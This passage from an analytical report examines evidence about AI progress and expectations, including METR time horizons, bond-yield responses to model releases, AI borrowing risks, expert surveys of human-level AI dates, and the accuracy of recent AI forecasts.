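A third measure, a combined chart of AI's "summers" and "winters", is less useful than it looks. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) combines sixteen published charts, scaling each so that its highest point is +10 and its lowest is −10. The result shows a winter from 1995 to 2010, but it measures how people remember the period. The scaling also gives every chart a full summer and a full winter, however mild its author thought the swings were. None of the charts included the Semantic Web, an attempt to make web pages readable by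 reasoning programs, although it produced a research boom between 2000 and 2010.

### The hype cycle and its tests

The best-known model of excitement about technology is the hype cycle, which the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995. A new technology attracts interest, and expectations climb to a peak. Failed projects then lead to a "trough of disillusionment", after which practical uses gradually bring wide adoption. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen explain that the curve is the sum of a bell-shaped curve for excitement, which rises and falls quickly, and an S-shaped curve for technical maturity, which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. The trough comes after excitement has faded but before the technology is mature.

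Real technologies seldom follow the whole path. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared in only one year's chart, and only a handful moved through the stages even roughly as the model predicts. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of the breakthrough technologies it traced went from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fell into the trough never came out. Together, its two estimates imply that only about half entered the trough.

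AI has had more than one boom, which does not fit the simple model. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen suggest treating AI as many technologies whose cycles overlap. Their example is software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. In 1996 one researcher warned that a company which ignored agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri", and three years later he admitted in a co-written article that expectations had been too high. Excitement about agents returned in the 2020s. Treating AI this way is reasonable as history, but if a technology can go through any number of cycles, almost any record will fit the model, and an investor cannot use it to tell whether a fall in excitement is temporary or permanent.

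### Progress and mood since 2020

In 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model that could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples. Specialists were impressed, but most of the public took no notice until ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, an improved model that OpenAI had finished training early that year. OpenAI trained it further to make its answers more helpful and added a free web page where anyone could talk to it. Much of the technical progress came before the excitement. The thirteen-year shift in researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence also came late, between the surveys of 2022 and 2023.

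METR's time horizons give the longest comparable record of progress over these years. The table combines the estimates for five well-known models listed in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) with the figure from METR's November 2026 report.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022, in ChatGPT | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
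| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Longest among public models | By November 2026 | 27 hours, on a newer set of tasks |

GPT-5 disappointed many users, who complained that it was only a little better than its predecessors and that OpenAI had withdrawn older models they liked. Some commentators concluded that progress was slowing. The table shows no slowdown, since the horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1 and about every four months between o1 and GPT-5. GPT-4 had seemed an enormous improvement partly because most people could compare it only with ChatGPT's first model. By August 2025 they had already used o1 and other intermediate models, so much of the gain since GPT-4 was familiar.

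The pessimism lasted for months. Twyman recalls in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed current agents as slop and said AGI was a decade away. In December, after trying newer coding agents, Karpathy wrote that they were transforming his profession. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had also decided that AI was in a slump, later said publicly that he had been wrong. These are two anecdotes, but both men were right to change their minds after the tools improved.

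Rapid improvement has also made the measurement less precise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks in the set, and the set had too few tasks that hard to show where it would fail. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was about seven months, but METR warned that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set.

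Critics have challenged what the chart means. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR took its human times from a very small group drawn largely from its staff's circles, and that its tasks rarely punish mistakes or require cooperation. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that a 50% success rate is a low standard for work that has to be reliable, and that recent gains may owe much to tools attached to the models, such as programs that check code. Both objections weaken any single figure more than they weaken the trend, since unrealistic tasks can still reveal improvement if they stay the same from one model to the next.

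Naam challenges the trend in METR's chart. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time in real research grew far more slowly than that trend between June and October 2026. OpenAI estimated that the agents' success rate on its four-to-eight-hour research tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. AI can therefore be improving quickly at real work and still be unreliable at it. Progress also depends on the kind of task. METR's November tests included scoring philosophical arguments, at which models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. Developers can train a model with automatic rewards when a computer can check its answers, but answers in philosophy are much harder to check this way.

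### What interest rates can reveal

Financial markets offer a measure of belief backed by money. Share prices depend on which companies win, so some economists prefer to look at government bonds. Their argument starts from the real interest rate, the return on safe lending after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Lenders must then offer savers a higher rate. In a simplified form:

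real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (γ × expected growth in consumption) − allowance for uncertainty

The number γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 2 and investors raised their forecast of annual consumption growth from 2% to 10%, the real interest rate would rise by 16 percentage points. Greater uncertainty lowers the rate, because people save more when they are unsure of the future. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in early 2023 to argue that long-term real rates were far too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI within thirty years.

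Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked instead at how bond yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus then moved their date for general AI earlier or later. Yields on long-term American government bonds fell around the releases, at some maturities by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that had moved the forecast date earlier.

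Investors did seem to respond, but in the opposite direction to what the simple theory predicts for faster growth. In the simplest version of the model, with γ at 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Thirty cuts to growth of that size would total about 1.5 percentage points, which is most of the usual growth per person in rich countries. Taken literally, the estimate is hard to believe unless much of the movement later reversed.

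Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. The gains from AI may go mainly to shareholders, so the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to gain less. Those shareholders may also be rich enough to save most of their gains, which would increase demand for safe assets. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that falling yields mean pessimism about growth. They argue that yields fall because AI could improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer.

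The kind of model released also seems to matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that bond yields fall around releases of closed models and rise around releases of models that anyone can download. These movements are decent evidence that investors take AI seriously, but they have too many possible explanations to show reliably what investors expect AI to do.

AI can also raise real rates even if no one expects it to transform the economy, because data centres require so much borrowing. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) suggests that this may be happening worldwide. Energy prices and worries about government debt were also pushing yields up, so the level of rates is not a direct measure of beliefs about AI.

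### The borrowing boom and the November fall

Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice the previous year's total and about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that their exposure exceeds $4 trillion, including commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets, such as leases and guarantees.

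The Bank called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Circular financing makes spending a less reliable measure of demand. If a chipmaker guarantees the debts of a company that buys its chips, the purchase appears to show an independent customer's confidence in AI, but the chipmaker is carrying part of the risk. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has backed other companies in its supply chain in this way.

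Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in value in a single week that month but later recovered some of it, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the main indices were down only 4% to 6% over three months, and that the Bank of England still considered valuations "stretched" on some measures.

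During the same weeks, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *AI #196*, Zvi mentions the proof alongside the market's fall, which he says was so large that President Trump intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive. Trouble at one company may therefore account for part of the fall. The Bank also thought that hedge funds had amplified the swings by reducing their borrowing. Investors may have been right to mark down AI companies despite such remarkable technical results, since proving a theorem does not bring in money to pay for data centres.

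### Why a bubble and real progress can coexist

In a bubble, prices rise well above what future profits justify. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and also that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. Both can be true, because even if AI is that important, the profits may come too late for investors or go to companies they don't own.

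Suppose a company borrows $100 billion at 6% interest to build data centres and must repay it in five equal yearly instalments of about $23.7 billion. After running costs, the data centres bring in $8 billion in the first year, $16 billion in the second and $32 billion in the third, as the company forecast. The company is still about $23 billion short over the first two years. If lenders are confident enough to cover the gap, its income exceeds the instalment by about $8 billion in the third year. If they lose confidence after the first year and stop lending, it goes bankrupt even though its income has matched its forecast.

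Competition can have a similar effect. If several companies build equally good models, they may have to cut prices until customers receive most of the benefit. Investors would then earn poor returns even though AI was valuable to the economy.

A crash would therefore be only modest evidence that the technology had stalled. Suppose someone thinks AI progress is equally likely to stall or continue over the next two years, and puts the chance of a crash at 60% if it stalls and 40% if it continues. A crash should then raise their probability of a stall from 50% to 60%. A flat line on METR's chart over the same two years should raise it much further.

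## Do predicted dates for human-level AI carry any information?

Share prices and bond yields show only indirectly when people expect advanced AI, but many people have named a year. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested whether those dates are informative. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

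To compare the predictions, Stuart Armstrong turned each one into a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If someone had dated only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, he did not adjust the date, because the two kinds were about equally common. The method involved some guesswork, since "within thirty years" could be a deadline or a range. It also discarded the uncertainty that careful forecasters had expressed, so I. J. Good's 1970 forecast of 1994, give or take ten years, became 1994.

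Predicted dates for human-level AI often differed by fifty years, but many predictions placed it about the same number of years after they were made. Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) placed it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The fifteen predictions that had failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing when they named a date.

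A cynical explanation for the cluster is that twenty years is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem important, and late enough that nobody can prove the prediction wrong during the predictor's career. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. That seems right, since two thirds of the expert predictions fell outside it.

Armstrong and Sotala also had more general reasons to distrust the predictions. Experts tend to judge well when they make the same kind of judgement often and quickly learn whether they were right. Nobody had built human-level AI, so nobody had had that practice in predicting it. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", the progress that comes from money and steady work, from insight, which depends on a new idea. Managers can estimate grind fairly well, but they asked how anyone would estimate when an insight such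 as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would come. People who forecast AI from the growth of computing power assume that it needs only grind, and Armstrong and Sotala complained that these forecasters often gave no argument for this.

### The Maes-Garreau law

Another cynical theory is that people predict transformative technology will arrive just within their own lifetimes because they hope it will save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, the editor of *Wired*, proposed this in 2007 and named it the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau.

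For the 55 predictions where Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, they compared the year the person could expect to die with the year the person gave for AI. If the law held, the two years should be close, but they were within five years of each other, either way, in only 12 of the 55 cases (22%). If the differences had been spread evenly over sixty years, about 17% would have fallen within that ten-year window by chance.

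That is good evidence against the law as Kelly stated it, but weaker evidence against wishful thinking in general. A thirty-year-old who hopes that AI will save her life doesn't need to predict that it will arrive only when she is eighty. A prediction of twenty years would suit her hopes just as well, and it would count against the law in this test.

### The misread column

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published database recorded how each person had arrived at a date, but not whether that person was an expert. The method column had eight possible entries, such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read "expert authority" as "this person is an expert". That label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, which matches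 the sizes of their expert and non-expert groups. Both men accepted the correction.

The label "expert" meant that a prediction rested on expert judgement without further reasons. It therefore included outsiders who relied on what experts had told them, such as Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the unreliable *Life* article about Shakey. It also excluded experts who explained their reasoning, such as the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. Five people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups because they had given reasons only some of the time.

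Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by what the people actually did:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People working on general intelligence were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, and four times as likely as people outside all three fields. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but he still thought every group except the outsiders favoured that range.

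The regrouped figures cannot show which group is right. AGI researchers may know more about the problem, or people who already expect AGI soon may be the ones who choose to work on it. The same uncertainty applies to Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, which put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040 at 50%. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, and that only 29 were among the hundred most-cited authors in AI. The AGI group typically gave earlier dates than the rest.

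Muehlhauser found a more basic problem with the collection. He worked with an edited version containing 65 forecasts, and about 70% of them came from three narrow groups:

- five from the first AI scientists, before 1971
- 18 from futurists who knew one another from the 1990s, many of them through two mailing lists
- 23 from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012

Kruel published most of his interviews on a website that MIRI had created, and one of the 1990s futurists had co-founded MIRI. The collection therefore drew heavily on its compilers' own circle, and machine-learning researchers might have given quite different dates. It also contains only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which is far too few to show that experts have consistently predicted human-level AI within twenty years over the past six decades.

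### Is AI always twenty years away?

A simple way to test the complaint that AI is always twenty years away is to subtract the year each forecast was made from the year it predicts, and plot the gap over time. If the complaint is right, the gap stays the same and the predicted date gets one year later every year. If forecasters stick to a date, the gap shrinks by one year every year. If they are learning that progress is faster than they thought, it shrinks faster.

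A forecaster can reasonably keep predicting that human-level AI is the same number of years away. Someone who thinks it has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, and who sees no sign of it getting closer, should always give it even odds of arriving within the next twenty years. But that person would be admitting that they had learned nothing about the date from recent research.

The best data for the test come from three surveys that asked nearly the same questions of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey, which 352 people answered (21% of those contacted). The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and the 2023 survey had 2,778. The dates in the table come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the gap in years is in brackets.

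| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 (9) | 2061 (45) | 2138 (122) |
| 2022 | 2029 (7) | 2060 (38) | 2164 (142) |
| 2023 | 2027 (4) | 2047 (24) | 2116 (93) |

The middle column contradicts the joke that human-level AI is "always twenty years away". The date for even odds barely moved between 2016 and 2022, so the gap shrank by about a year per year, and it then shrank by fourteen years in the next year. The gap in the 10% column shrank by only five years in seven, because the date slipped from 2025 to 2029 before moving back to 2027. The date for full automation moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, so that gap grew, which is worse than the joke predicts. The date then moved 48 years earlier.

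Another study, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), compares the answers that one group of researchers gave in 2016 and 2019. Their date for even odds of human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, so their estimate of the time remaining grew by eleven years. A fresh sample in 2019 gave 2060, compared with 2058 for the comparable sample in 2016. AI progressed rapidly in the late 2010s, but these researchers did not conclude that human-level AI was getting closer.

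The old complaint that human-level AI is always the same number of years away looks stronger if we add the 2012–13 survey to the series. The predicted date was about 27 years away in that survey and 24 years away in 2023. But Müller and Bostrom, who ran the earlier survey, used an easier definition of HLMI and sampled many AGI enthusiasts, both of which would tend to produce earlier dates. A chart that combines different surveys can therefore show a constant gap even when no single group's predictions have kept one.

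### The thirteen-year jump

The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues, up from two in 2022. Respondents from the four new venues held similar views to the rest, so the new sample does not explain why the predicted date for HLMI jumped. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT was released and two widely publicised open letters warned about the dangers of AI.

Respondents' predictions about particular tasks changed much less. In both years they estimated when AI would be able to do 32 specific things, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and on average those dates moved only one year earlier. Eleven of the 32 moved later. Of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, 15 now had later dates than in 2016. Researchers may have become more confident about the last and hardest steps, which no short task captures. Or general excitement may have affected their answers to a vague question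 about everything more than their answers to precise ones. The surveys don't show which explanation is right, but the second possibility is a reason not to treat the whole thirteen-year change as a response to evidence.

The larger sample made the average more precise, but researchers' individual forecasts in 2023 still ranged very widely.

### How wording changes the answer

Half the respondents in 2023 named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The others gave the chance that it would exist within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Both questions ask for the same information, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents to the first put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in about 2040, while respondents to the second put it 34 years away, in about 2057. This 17-year gap is larger than the thirteen-year jump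 in the forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The jump is still real, because both surveys used both wordings, and even the later answer in 2023 was nearer than the 37 years that the two wordings together had produced in 2022.

The gap between the even-odds dates for HLMI (2047) and full automation of labour (2116) is much larger still. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task, as the HLMI question specified, should also be able to do every occupation, as the full automation question specified. Yet the date for full automation is 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues interpret full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have read it that way, but both questions included an instruction to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

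The order of the questions may have mattered more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job probably leads people to give a later date than thinking about "tasks" in general. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which may also have made their dates earlier.

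Respondents to the survey also estimated how much of the distance to human level their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Projecting those rates forward gives 19 years. Estimates from one survey in one month therefore range from 17 to 93 years, depending on how the question is asked. Changes between surveys that keep the same wording are more informative than any of the dates.

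Predicted dates also depend on who is asked. In 2025 a group of volunteers forecasting AI progress gave a median date of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Excluding physical tasks makes the goal easier, but that seems unlikely to explain all of the difference from 2047. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people in this group who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as those who expected it later, so accuracy over one year did not show whose long-range date to believe.

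### The expert panel of spring 2026

By early 2026, no later survey had matched the size of the 2023 one. The best recent substitute is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a round held between 20 April and 11 May.

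LEAP's definition of AGI is unusually exact. For every mainly non-physical occupation, a system on sale to the public must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. The panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did happen, the expert's median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

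The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century, so it is easy to misquote. Combining the two answers gives about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), which reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The experts also had to allow for the time their colleagues would take to agree, so the date is later than the one they would give for the technology alone.

In the same round, panellists also rated the effect AI would have by 2040 on a scale where electricity scores 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. On average, experts put a 35% chance on level 9 or 10, which is roughly what this report means by transformative AI. Yet their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. Both can be true if AI transforms society before it can do nearly every office job, and averages and medians are not strictly comparable. But someone could make the panel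 sound hopeful or cautious by choosing which answer to quote.

Nine months earlier, 264 experts and superforecasters had answered the same question on this scale. Experts' average expectation then rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups moved modestly in the direction of the evidence, before METR's November report.

### One group's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more openly than almost anyone else. It became famous in April 2025 for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year for this to happen, which is different from the year by which the chance reaches 50%. Many readers took 2027 as the date the group expected.

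Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative chance passes 50%. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of the scenario, said at the time that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that others on the team had later medians. It suggested treating the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. When newspapers later reported that the group had postponed its forecast, several compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was.

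The medians have moved a long way. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists them for Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his colleague Eli Lifland. They now define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though some of the early figures were reconstructed from looser statements. The last row comes from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both men's dates about a year and a half earlier.

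| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 by December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo easily passes the gap test up to the start of 2025, because he kept his date at 2027 for two years while the gap shrank. Over the next twelve months he moved his date more than three years later, so the gap grew by more than two years. Lifland moved his date earlier at every revision between 2021 and April 2025. A long run of revisions in one direction can mean that new evidence kept surprising the forecaster, but it can also mean that the forecaster is reacting too slowly, because anyone who can foresee the next revision ought to make it now.

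In 2021 Lifland deliberately discounted what he heard because he thought people who worked on AI safety were more likely than others to expect AGI soon. In 2022 he moved his forecast to 2050 after underestimating how fast models would improve on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. He attributes a later move, to 2035 in mid-2024, partly to spending a lot of time with people who expected AGI sooner. Their influence is a much weaker reason to change a forecast than a test result, so agreement within such a group is weaker evidence than it seems.

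The delays of 2025 also had several causes. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic persuaded Kokotajlo with an argument about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work, and he suspected that slowing gains from training larger models had influenced him too. Corrections to the group's forecasting model pushed Lifland's date back, and a new model pushed it back further. AI was also improving more slowly than in the scenario, at about 65% of the predicted pace on measurable quantities, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

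By April 2026 the evidence pointed the other way. New models had kept METR's time horizons on their fast recent trend, and Kokotajlo used these measurements to cut his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also made a change based on judgement. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from his group, the AI Futures Project, defends such judgement on the ground that a forecaster's intuitions improve with the number of facts and arguments considered.

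### From programming speed to a date

In August the group added a method that makes its assumptions easier to see. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without it. They start from how much AI speeds up programming today. If it doubles programmers' speed, the speed-up is 2 and the gain is 1. They assume that the gain keeps doubling at a steady rate:

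months to go = doubling time × log₂ [(speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for the automated coder. The gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The predicted date depends heavily on the first estimate, the speed-up from AI, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at a factor of about 4 on average, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. An earlier experiment by METR found a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because the keenest users of AI were less willing to take part. Using 1.2, with the same method and the same other two estimates, gives May 2029, which is 20 months later.

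The forecasters combined this method with others and with their own judgement. Kokotajlo gave even odds by November 2027, Brendan Halstead by January 2029 and Lifland by January 2030. Lifland's range ran from a 10% chance by June 2027 to a 90% chance by October 2070. All these dates now assumed that AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible and that no government would slow it down.

### The November update

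Three months later the group moved its dates sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all consider it likely that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027. They define this as an AI good enough that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028.

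Their main reason was METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI alone had multiplied that pace by 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When something so improbable seems to happen, either the model or the measurement is wrong. METR's own range for the total speed-up started at 1.3 and rested largely on unpublished evidence.

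The group checked the result with several simpler methods, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. One extends a trend in AI's skill at choosing which experiments to run, another uses people's reports of their own productivity, and another uses Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated. These methods support the result less than the same number of independent checks would, because they could share errors. If rapid progress inside one company is temporary, or if staff there overrate their tools, several of the methods will be wrong at once.

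Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many forecasters needed METR's report only because they had ignored months of similar statements from the companies. Naam draws nearly the opposite lesson from his figures for real research tasks at OpenAI, which also fell well behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The two kinds of evidence measure different things, since a company can greatly speed up its research by giving AI many short tasks even while AI still fails at long ones.

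People can at least check the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher soon. If one has not arrived by January 2028, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, the group's central expectation will have failed within fourteen months of publication.

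## How accurate have recent short-range forecasts of AI been?

Most forecasts of human-level AI are not due yet, but we can now score many forecasts of what AI would do within one to three years. The largest early collection comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. The organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for reasoning that improved other people's forecasts. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

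### The 2022 tournament

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute highlights four about AI and compares each outcome with the probability each group had given it.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
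| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four questions were not independent, because better language models raised the scores on all of them. Anyone who underestimated language models in October 2022 was likely to be wrong on all four, so the errors in the table are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the questions had been independent, the chance of all four outcomes would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'.

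The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 32 times as much and the median expert 60 times as much. In both fields the superforecasters expected less change than the experts, which made them more accurate about climate technology and less accurate about AI.

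Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two rules that need no expertise: assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The comparison combines all subjects, so it does not show that extending a trend would have predicted the AI results.

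Participants who expected AI or anything else to cause a catastrophe by 2100 were no more or less accurate on these short-range questions than those who did not. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A more enthusiastic group of 421 people made forecasts around the start of 2025. The AI Digest recruited them through its monthly newsletter about AI and social media. Most had worked on or studied AI, but usually for no more than five years. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Three quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results on five benchmarks.

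| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

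Where the table gives two starting scores, the second is for OpenAI's o3 model, whose results the AI Digest added after the survey had opened. The FrontierMath forecast was very accurate, but it is less impressive than it looks because some respondents already knew that the score had jumped from 2% to 24%.

Respondents' forecasts were least accurate on hacking, where they were too low. Some respondents did not extend the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. They overestimated scores on SWE-Bench. They knew that companies tune their models to this test and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start climbing, but the scores levelled off earlier than they expected.

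Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. They gave 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping with biological, chemical and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. Many respondents had argued that AI would struggle to invent new weapons threats. They may have been right, but they underestimated the chance that a model would give enough help to people with only basic training, which could also raise the rating.

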